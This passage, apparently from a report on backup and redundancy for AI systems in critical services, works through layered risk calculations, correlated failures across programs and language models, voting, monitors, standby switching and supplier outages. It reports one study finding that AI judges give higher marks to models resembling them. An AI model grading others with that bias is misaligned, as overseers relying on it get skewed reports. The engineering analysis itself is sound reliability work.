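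Stops are expensive, so the quality of the operator still matters. With no language model acting, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a stop. Three of the four models cut that to between 5 and 8 with a check between their proposals and the plant. The fourth, the very small Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check, 7 with fixed rules as the check, and 15 with a language model as the judge. The simpler check did much better here, but one small model can't settle whether AI checkers work in general. The simulated clock also paused while the models were deciding, so the experiment doesn't show that they would be quick enough in a real plant.

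Trips can fail as well. One of the simulated faults leaves the reactor's vent able to open only a fifth of the way, so a trip that should open it fully has little effect. Another fault makes the control system read the reactor pressure 1.2 bar too low. The trips still work then, because the simulation gives them the true pressure. A real plant has to install and maintain separate sensors to get the same protection.

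Layering can make a backup for the AI unnecessary. In the hydrogen system mentioned above, the AI predicts how leaked gas will spread and shows operators the result, while a separate conventional unit controls the emergency shutdown. The designers provided no backup for the AI because the shutdown works without it.

Some plants have relied on a person for the last step in preventing an overfill. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) describes a terminal where ships delivered kerosene and ethanol. If a tank got too full, an alarm sounded and someone had to tell the ship to stop pumping. The review followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which began with an overfilled petrol tank. For large petrol tanks, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage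 sites* (2009) made fully automatic overfill protection the benchmark.

### How much risk remains

A rough calculation shows what each fallback might contribute. Suppose an AI fails on 1 shift in 1,000, or 100 shifts in 100,000. A second AI misses 40% of those failures, and a person then has to deal with the ones it missed. The person fails 10% of the time if drilled and 50% if not. These figures are invented, but the method is common in industry. For the drilled person, the remaining risk is

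0.001 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.00004,

or 4 per 100,000 shifts. For the undrilled person it is 20.

| What is behind the AI | Unhandled failures per 100,000 shifts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| An undrilled person | 50 |
| A second AI | 40 |
| A second AI and an undrilled person | 20 |
| A drilled person | 10 |
| A second AI and a drilled person | 4 |

On these figures, a drilled person alone does better than a second AI backed up by an undrilled person. This assumes that something alerts the person to the failure, which is optimistic when the AI's output is wrong but looks right.

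Multiplying the failure rates underestimates the risk, because some failures are harder than others, and the hard ones, such as a wrong forecast for an unprecedented heat wave, tend to get past every layer. Suppose 20 of the 100 failures are hard. The second AI misses 18 of them and 22 of the other 80, which is still 40% overall. The drilled person fails on 40% of the hard cases and 2.5% of the rest, which is still 10% overall. But 18 of the 40 cases that reach the person are hard, so the remaining risk is 18 × 0.4 + 22 × 0.025, or 7.75 per 100,000 shifts, almost double the first estimate.

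Chemical companies call this kind of calculation *layer of protection analysis*. According to *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*, a consultancy paper, it is valid only if companies follow its rules, including those for what counts as an independent layer. Chambers and colleagues examined seven such analyses in detail and found that companies often fell short. Some were inconsistent in how they treated dependence between an accident's causes and the layers meant to stop it. Others split a cause into several parts and assumed the parts were independent, which could have made accidents look unrealistically rare. Estimates of human error dominated many of the figures, yet only one analysis tested how much the answer would change if an assumption was wrong.

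The industry's standard, IEC 61511, limits the risk reduction a company can claim for an ordinary control system used as a protection layer to a factor of less than ten, according to the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016). The control system includes the operators' actions, so the drilled person in the example, who fails one time in ten, is already at that limit.

### The case against a human fallback

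A person who can't act in time adds almost no safety and may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading.

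Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some responsibility, since police said a television show had been streaming on the driver's phone, and someone watching the road might have braked. But Uber had relied on a person to watch the road for hours while the car nearly always drove without help, and Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people can't do that reliably.

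Elish reports that Google's engineers decided they couldn't reasonably solve the "handoff problem", which arises when a car does all the driving except in the most difficult or unexpected situations. So they set out to build a car that needed no driver, and the project became Waymo.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a machine can be safer without a driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police.

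Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar result, though they relied on Waymo for the mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (only 35% fewer in San Francisco).

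These comparisons with human drivers don't show how the cars would do without any human help, because Waymo still has remote staff. The company removed the person who would have had to grab the wheel within a second or two, but kept people for decisions that can wait. This is sensible for a car that can usually stop safely when it can't go on, provided that there are enough remote staff. Crash rates are also a poor measure of what happens when many cars need help at once. They don't include cars that block a fire engine without crashing, so the stoppages in the San Francisco power cut barely affect them.

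An airliner, an intensive-care unit or a power grid can't stop safely the way a car can pull over. Someone or something has to keep it running, perhaps for days and in conditions nobody planned for, and so far few machines can do that alone. Elish's cases are a reason to use a person as the fallback only for jobs where they have enough time to act, instruments that still work when the AI doesn't, and the authority to overrule it.

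## How much safety a second AI system adds

The risk figures above assumed that a second AI misses 40% of the first one's failures. If the two systems instead failed independently, each on 1 case in 100 (*p* = 0.01), both would fail on *p*² of cases, or 1 in 10,000. The second system would then miss only 1% of the first one's failures, and the service would fail a hundred times less often than with one system.

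Two systems are independent if, when one fails, the other is no more likely to fail than usual. This is rarely true of two forecasting models that face the same heat wave.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often allow for this with the *beta-factor model*, which treats a fixed share of each system's failures, *β*, as having a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software company's help page, calls it the most basic model of its kind, because it assumes that a common cause disables every component at once. If 10% of failures are shared, the chance that both systems fail is

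*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011.

The second term, the chance of two separate failures at the same moment, is so small that the basic model leaves it out. With these figures, the second system makes the service about nine times safer instead of a hundred. A third system of the same kind would add almost nothing, since the shared failures would disable it too, but halving *β* would nearly halve the risk.

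The model is easy to use, but the user has to supply *β*, and the model doesn't explain why separate systems would fail together. Two independently written programs have no shared cause of failure as obvious as a flooded basement.

### Hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, traced such joint failures to hard cases, like those that nearly doubled the remaining risk in the earlier calculation. Imagine all the teams that could have built a system for a certain job, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them whose system would fail on case *x*. Now pick two teams at random and keep them apart. On case *x*, each team's system fails with probability *θ*(*x*), so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of *θ*² across all cases. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square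 minus the square of its average,

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The term (E[*θ*])² is the estimate that simple multiplication gives. The variance measures how much difficulty varies from case to case, and it can't be negative. On average, systems built by two teams from the same pool will therefore fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every case is equally hard.

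Suppose two teams each build an AI system without communicating. Each system has a failure rate of 0.001 on easy cases, which make up 99% of the total, and 0.5 on hard cases, which make up the other 1%. One system fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599 of cases, or 0.6%. Both fail on 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Squaring 0.00599 would give 0.000036, about 70 times too low. When one system fails, the other also fails 42% of the time.

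Uneven difficulty can sharply increase the number of extra systems needed. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical example in which some cases are harder than others and the average program fails 2 times in 10,000. Bringing failures below one in a billion by voting would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the uneven difficulty. If more than half of all programs would fail on a certain case, adding voters makes the wrong answer there more likely.

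Their result is an average over all the pairs that the pool might produce. A particular pair may, by luck, fail on different cases.

### Choosing different methods on purpose

An organisation doesn't have to rely on luck, because it can tell the two teams to work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

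P(both fail) = E[*θ*₁]E[*θ*₂] + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

For example, one forecasting method might fail more often during heat waves and another on public holidays. We assume that each method has the failure rates used above, with its own 1% of hard days, and that no holiday falls in a heat wave.

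| Two systems that each fail on 0.6% of cases | Cases per million on which both fail |
|---|---|
| The same cases are hard for both | 2,501 |
| Failures are independent | 36 |
| Different cases are hard for each | 11 |

The individual systems are equally good in all three rows. The rows differ in whether anyone found a method that performs poorly on different days from the first, and the mathematics does not guarantee that such a method exists.

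### The experiment with 27 programs

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer counts. Engineers had hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

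Students at a university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 programs to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran it on a million simulated cases and checked its answers against those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

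The programs were good: six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. All the shared faults found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that three points on a straight line can form. Programs with seemingly unrelated mistakes also failed together, because the same awkward input triggered both mistakes.

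Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that Knight and Leveson's project was small, that its student programmers had followed a casual process, and that the testing was inadequate. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults in the code but had never tested whether programs failed together, which is what defeats a majority vote. The critics' 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, leaving less room for programs to differ. A larger project led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part, tested 20 programs for coincident failures and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

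The critics may be right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared faults, since nobody had compared processes in a controlled experiment. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still called the question of correlated faults debatable. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem.

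Knight and Leveson still found that extra programs helped. Groups of three of their programs failed about 4 times in 100,000, compared with 70 times in 100,000 for a single program. In the NASA project, groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single programs. Those are large gains, but given the individual failure rates in Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million times if the programs had failed independently.

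N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, notes that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Whether the versions differ enough depends on how much the models have in common.

### How often language models make the same mistake

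When two AI systems both get a case wrong, neither can supply the correct answer. Comparing their answers can still reveal an error, unless both give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% of the time in the second. Random guessing would give 33% and 12.7%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

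Raw agreement can mislead, because two good systems agree often simply by being right. *Error consistency* corrects for this. It takes the share of cases on which two systems are both right or both wrong, *c*, and compares it with the share expected from independent systems of the same accuracy, *e*:

*k* = (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Two systems that are each 90% accurate would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases if their errors were independent. If they match on 90% instead, *k* is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, and both are wrong on 5% of cases rather than 1%.

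Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced *CAPA*, a measure that counts them as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a near tie counts for less than a confident choice. As with error consistency, zero means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 is the maximum. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. A more capable second AI makes fewer mistakes, but the first AI may make a larger share of those same mistakes.

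The same similarity can bias an AI that checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B, judged a small model from its own family to be right 71% of the time and a stronger model from another family to be right 67% of the time.

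Newer work mostly asks what larger groups of models add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one followed from the other. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. However many judges of this kind join the panel, it can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

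Voting did even worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted those that were right.

Models can share errors in numerical estimates too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. Two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same question, which averaging can't correct. A control room that averages several forecasts, as ERCOT does, has reason to check whether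 its own models share errors in this way, though weather and load models differ greatly from language models.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas Chen's best estimate from the correlations between pairs was 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those 17 problems. The count is small, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0% and 8.1%, and later models may well solve some of these problems. The result still suggests that figures for pairs are a poor basis for estimating the risk for a large group.

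### Where the overlap comes from

Language models share training data because their developers draw on much of the same public text. The models also share designs and training methods. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, lists data, architecture, alignment (the training that shapes a model's behaviour) and prompt wording among the reasons models fail on the same questions.

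Some products share more than that, because two suppliers may have adapted the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model that handles images and an earlier text-only one were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. The first appears to be built on the second, which would explain the overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. This is harder to explain, because the researchers knew of no public link between the two, and a buyer who saw only the brand names would have counted them as a diverse pair.

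Developers also use existing models to label training data and score answers, because human labelling is slow and expensive. A new model may then pick up those models' mistakes along with their knowledge.

It remains unclear how much of the overlap in errors is due to hard questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on working out what their teammates believed or would do. Three copies of one Claude model were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on the model. Shared difficulty alone predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times, so it explained most of the excess, and mixing different models didn't remove the excess. Kohli, by contrast, could attribute only about 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed,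 and a question that is easy for people can be hard for every model.

### Does a different supplier help?

Buying the second AI from another company should help somewhat, but the benefit depends on how rare the errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two systems with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*:

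P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one experiment, 15 models judged true and false claims, and a simple classifier was trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Errors were common in this experiment, so about half of the shared errors would have occurred even without correlation, and accuracy mattered at least as much as diversity.

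Correlation matters more when errors are rare. If each system is wrong once in 100 cases, the same drop in correlation reduces joint errors from about 37 to 27 in 10,000, a cut of more than a quarter. Independent systems would both be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000, so correlation accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Errors in critical systems are usually rare, so a less accurate but truly different backup can be the better choice.

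Whether two AI models come from different companies is only a rough guide to how different they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models write, using the kind of program that compresses computer files. Two answers with similar patterns compress better together than apart. The comparison corrected for length and for how often each character occurs, so that it measured similarity in structure. Models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions. The link was modest. When groups of five models chosen for their differences answered by majority vote, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. That is a worthwhile gain from a simple test, but the models' errors were still far from independent.

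### Measuring overlap in one's own cases

These figures don't show how often two particular products would both be wrong about the same patient at a given hospital. The hospital can find out by running both on past cases whose right answers are now known, and counting how often both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, and both are wrong. The table gives an invented example with 2,000 scans.

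| | Second AI right | Second AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First AI right | 1,922 | 38 |
| First AI wrong | 28 | 12 |

The first AI was wrong on 40 of the 2,000 scans and the second on 50. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on one scan (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.025), but both were wrong on 12. The second AI missed 12 of the first one's 40 errors, or 30%, which is the figure to use in a risk calculation like the one above. The correlation between their errors is about 0.25.

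Forty errors are too few for a precise answer. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard calculation that Chen also used, gives a 95% interval from about 17% to 47%. To estimate a share *q* to within plus or minus *w*, an organisation needs roughly

4*q*(1 − *q*)/*w*²

failures of the main system. For a share near 40% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 96 failures. If the AI fails on 1 case in 100, the log must hold about 9,600 cases, which a busy imaging department could collect within a year. If it fails on 1 shift in 1,000, the log would need 96,000 shifts, or nearly 90 years at three shifts a day.

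Even if two systems never fail together in *n* logged cases, the true rate of joint failure could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a joint failure.

Deliberately testing hard cases reduces the number of tests needed to estimate how often both systems fail together. In the example where 1% of cases are hard, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten hard cases and two or three joint failures. A sample of 400 hard cases would yield about 100 joint failures, a rate of 25%. Multiplying that rate by the 1% of cases that are hard gives the overall rate of 0.25%. This method works only if the organisation can recognise hard cases in advance and knows how common they are.

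Forecasting models can also be compared without waiting for a failure, because every daily forecast has some error. A year of daily errors from two models is enough to estimate a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.07, if the days are roughly independent. Models whose errors differ on ordinary days may still go wrong together on extreme ones, so the worst days should be analysed separately.

When nobody knows the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both systems to judge two statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both systems accept both statements, they share an error. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two systems that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two systems that are right.

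The log can distort the result in either direction. Wrong entries in the answer key make both systems seem to fail together when both were right. Past cases that one supplier used for training will make its product look better than it is. Both systems should receive only the information available at the time, since a forecast tested with the actual weather has an unfair advantage over one that had to predict it.

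The measurement also no longer holds once either system changes. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if a hospital sends both suppliers the same list of missed scans. Each product would improve on those scans, but the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that neither supplier had been shown.

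## Connecting, supplying and testing backup systems

Two AI systems that fail on different cases make a service safer only if something compares their answers or switches from one to the other. How an organisation connects them determines which errors it catches.

### Agreement, voting and monitors

Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for brain bleeds on 10,000 head scans, 1,000 of which show one. Each AI it could use misses 10% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 2% of the clear scans, and the AIs' errors are independent. The hospital could add a second AI or a *monitor*, a simpler program that rechecks the scans the first AI has passed as clear. On a lenient setting, the monitor finds 40% of the missed bleeds and wrongly flags 1% of the clear scans it checks. On a strict setting, it finds 80% of the missed bleeds and wrongly flags 8% of the clear scans. These numbers are invented.

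| Arrangement | Bleeds missed (of 1,000) | Clear scans flagged (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 100 | 180 |
| Two AIs, either can flag | 10 | 356 |
| Two AIs, both must flag | 190 | 4 |
| Three AIs, two must flag | 28 | 11 |
| One AI and a lenient monitor | 60 | 268 |
| One AI and a strict monitor | 20 | 886 |

When two AIs check the same scan, letting either one flag it makes sense if a miss is much worse than a false alarm and someone has time to look at the extra scans. Requiring both systems to agree suits actions that are themselves harmful, such as cutting off power to a district. When two systems disagree, their answers alone don't show which one is wrong, so the designer has to choose a default in advance, usually the safer action or a call to a person.

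*Two-out-of-three voting* reduces both kinds of error, and two systems can keep working while engineers repair the third. But it costs more, and shared errors weaken it. If each AI missed 40% of the bleeds that another missed, as in the earlier risk calculation, the vote would miss at least 40 bleeds, compared with 28 if the errors were independent. If either of two AIs could flag a bleed, the pair would also miss 40, compared with 10 if the errors were independent.

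A monitor works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as in the Simplex architecture. It's usually cheaper than a second AI, and staff can adjust it. But on the strict setting, about nine in ten of its flags are false, and people who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them.

None of this works directly on free text. Two draft reports can describe the same bleed in different words, or differ only by the word "no" and mean opposite things. Each AI can also fill in a short form (bleed or no bleed, which side, how large) so that the forms can be compared, but this catches only disagreements about things the form covers. Another AI can judge whether two texts mean the same, but AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them. Software can sometimes test the text itself, for example by running a piece of code or checking a drug dose against the permitted range. For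 the rest, a person has to read both versions.

### Standby systems

A standby system does none of the work until the main system fails. If it is already running, it can take over within seconds and staff can see whether it works, but it costs nearly as much as the main system and the same bad update may affect both. A standby that somebody has to start is cheaper and easier to isolate, and it suits work that can wait, as long as it can be relied on to start.

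A backup system also needs a way to determine when the main system has failed. Suppose a program sends the main AI a test request every ten seconds, and even a healthy service randomly fails to answer 1% of them.

| Failures in a row before switching | Time to react to a real outage | Average time between needless switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 28 hours |
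| 3 | 30 seconds | 117 days |

Waiting for a third failure delays the switch by only twenty seconds and prevents nearly all needless switches. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true intervals would be shorter. No setting in the table would detect an AI that responds promptly but gives wrong answers.

The switch can also lose information. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey, 2026) tested 750 switches between suppliers of language models. A plain switch kept the service running but lost almost all of the conversation. Pandey's own design, which forwards the history to the new supplier, preserved it 99.2% of the time. In a hospital, the lost history might include an allergy that a nurse had mentioned earlier.

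Many organisations leave the switching to a *gateway*, a program that passes each request to one of several suppliers. Pandey and Singh (2026) found a fault while testing one, which they describe in *FailureAtlas*. When two requests in the same conversation arrived together, the gateway overwrote one with the other, losing part of the conversation. Ordinary monitoring did not detect the loss because every request still counted as successful.

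### Making the supply independent

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, from three competing companies, had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Duke University's service notice, *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), listed problems with both OpenAI and Anthropic that morning, so anyone there who used one as a backup for the other may have had neither.

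A second model maker is therefore only part of an independent supply. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined failures at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the company's language-model services. The backup also needs its own cloud company, network route and power source. Even with the right contracts, a hospital might have both network cables leaving the building through the same duct.

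An *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can run on the organisation's own computers. Nobody can switch it off remotely, the way Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, and it stays the same until someone changes it, so old test results remain valid. But the organisation has to keep it working. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and traced the main difficulties to settings, deployment and surrounding software rather than to flaws in the models. A model that staff downloaded a year ago and have never started may well fail for one of these reasons.

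Each model also needs its own settings. A *prompt*, the written instructions that steer a language model, may not work on another model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts tuned for one model to another in 49 pairings. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. On a language-reasoning test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), such moves lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. The typical effect is small, but when *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tried shortened prompts on six models, one prompt failed on every model but its own.

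Thresholds have the same problem. A hospital may catch nearly all bleeds by flagging every scan that its main model scores above 0.7. If the backup scores the same bleeds around 0.5, that threshold would miss most of them. The hospital should therefore store a tested prompt, a threshold and a set of cases with known answers for each model, and rerun the cases whenever the model changes.

### The surge after a supplier fails

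A backup supplier may have enough capacity for one hospital but not for every customer of the supplier that failed. Suppose three suppliers handle 50, 30 and 20 requests a second, and the two smaller ones could handle at most 40 and 25. If the largest fails and all its customers move to the other two, those two receive 100 requests a second but can handle only 65. More than a third of the requests fail, including some from the smaller suppliers' original customers.

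Users switching from one AI service to another may have contributed to real outages. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed, and attributes Perplexity's trouble to a surge in requests. In March 2026, Claude went down while people were leaving ChatGPT for it in protest at an OpenAI defence contract. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the influx might help explain the failure. Neither report establishes that users switching services caused the trouble.

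Automatic retries make a surge worse. In another of Pandey and Singh's tests, 100 programs all retried at the same fixed interval after a supplier had a momentary fault. Each wave of retries hit the supplier's limit, and 25% of the requests failed permanently. Random delays between retries spread the load.

An organisation can pay for reserved capacity, but it should ask whether the supplier has promised the same reserve to other customers who would need it on the same day. It can also choose a less obvious second supplier or keep a local model for its most urgent work.

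### The radio beacons behind satellite navigation

The FAA keeps an older network of ground stations, called VORs (very high frequency omnidirectional ranges), as a backup for the Global Positioning System (GPS). Someone can jam GPS by drowning out its signals, or *spoof* it by sending false ones. Each VOR sends out a radio signal that a receiver in an aircraft can use to work out the aircraft's direction from the station.

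The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) explains how pilots would use the agency's minimum operational network of beacons. A pilot who loses GPS at 5,000 feet or more above the ground can fly from beacon to beacon until the signal returns, or divert to one of 194 designated airports and land there without GPS or radar. At least one of these airports should be within 100 nautical miles (185 km). The network is mainly for small aircraft. Airliners have a separate backup that measures their distance from ground stations, and the FAA is still extending this system.

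Keeping every beacon was too expensive. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that more than 95% had outlasted their economic life and would cost $1 billion to replace. So the FAA extended the remaining beacons' usable range at 5,000 feet from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which allowed it to close others. By July 2025 it had closed 200 of the 896 beacons in the 48 contiguous states and planned to close another 102, leaving 594.

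The plan has since changed. Lawrence (2026) announced in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, an April briefing, that the programme would close in July 2026 because of limited funds and other priorities. The FAA had shut 215 stations by then. It will keep more stations than planned, but was still revising the list of those to keep. Most of the equipment is over 30 years old, and the agency has no contract to replace it. One option for maintaining more than 700 beacons is to strip some for parts.

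Coverage also has gaps. FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal from the programme's staff, attributes them to the early closure and to limits that test flights had revealed. It argues that the pattern is too complex for every pilot to work out with many beacons out of service. FAA's *Charting Group Minutes* (2026) record that several people at an April meeting wanted pilots to have the information but opposed printing it on charts, partly because coverage changes. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US government's audit office, found in September that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks of jamming and spoofing.

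Even in this condition, the beacons have a great advantage as a backup because they share very little with GPS. They stand on the ground and use different frequencies and receivers, so a fault in the satellites can't affect them. A backup without AI often has the same advantage over a second AI. A pressure gauge or a written rule shares no training data, model supplier or cloud company with the AI system it replaces.

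A backup without AI can still share a weakness with the AI. The control room's spreadsheet, for example, relies on similar past days, and an unprecedented heat wave has none. Old equipment can also come to depend on new equipment. The FAA advises pilots to practise landing by beacon without loading the approach into their GPS.

### Testing the switch and the return

A standby can break months before anyone needs it. If it breaks at random *λ* times a year and only a test reveals the fault, with tests *T* years apart, it will be out of action for a share of the time equal to roughly

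*λT*/2.

A standby that breaks on average once every five years (*λ* = 0.2 a year) is out of action about 10% of the time if it is tested yearly, and less than 1% if it is tested monthly.

The most realistic test is to cut off the main system without warning the backup's operators. With notice, they would start the backup early, renew its expired password and clear the queue. Engineers should run the first tests at a quiet hour, with the main system ready to resume and someone present who has the authority to stop the test. After each switch-over, they should run cases with known answers through the backup, since a gateway can report success while losing data.

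A full-load test makes the backup carry all the work through the busiest part of a day. This can expose a limit on requests or licences that a trial with 5% of the traffic would never reach. It won't reproduce the surge that occurs when an outage sends many customers to the same backup at once, because the other customers' usual suppliers are working normally during the test.

The return to normal needs its own test. On 23 July 2026, routine maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers spread to more network devices than intended and cut traffic to and from a whole region. OpenAI (2026) reports that service began to recover after three and a half hours. The supplier's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then started dropping traffic in other regions, and full recovery took another three hours. OpenAI said it would expand its tests to cover recovery as well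 as failure. A hospital would also have to copy everything staff recorded during the outage into the main system, and make sure the main and backup systems never both send out instructions.

### When redundancy makes things worse

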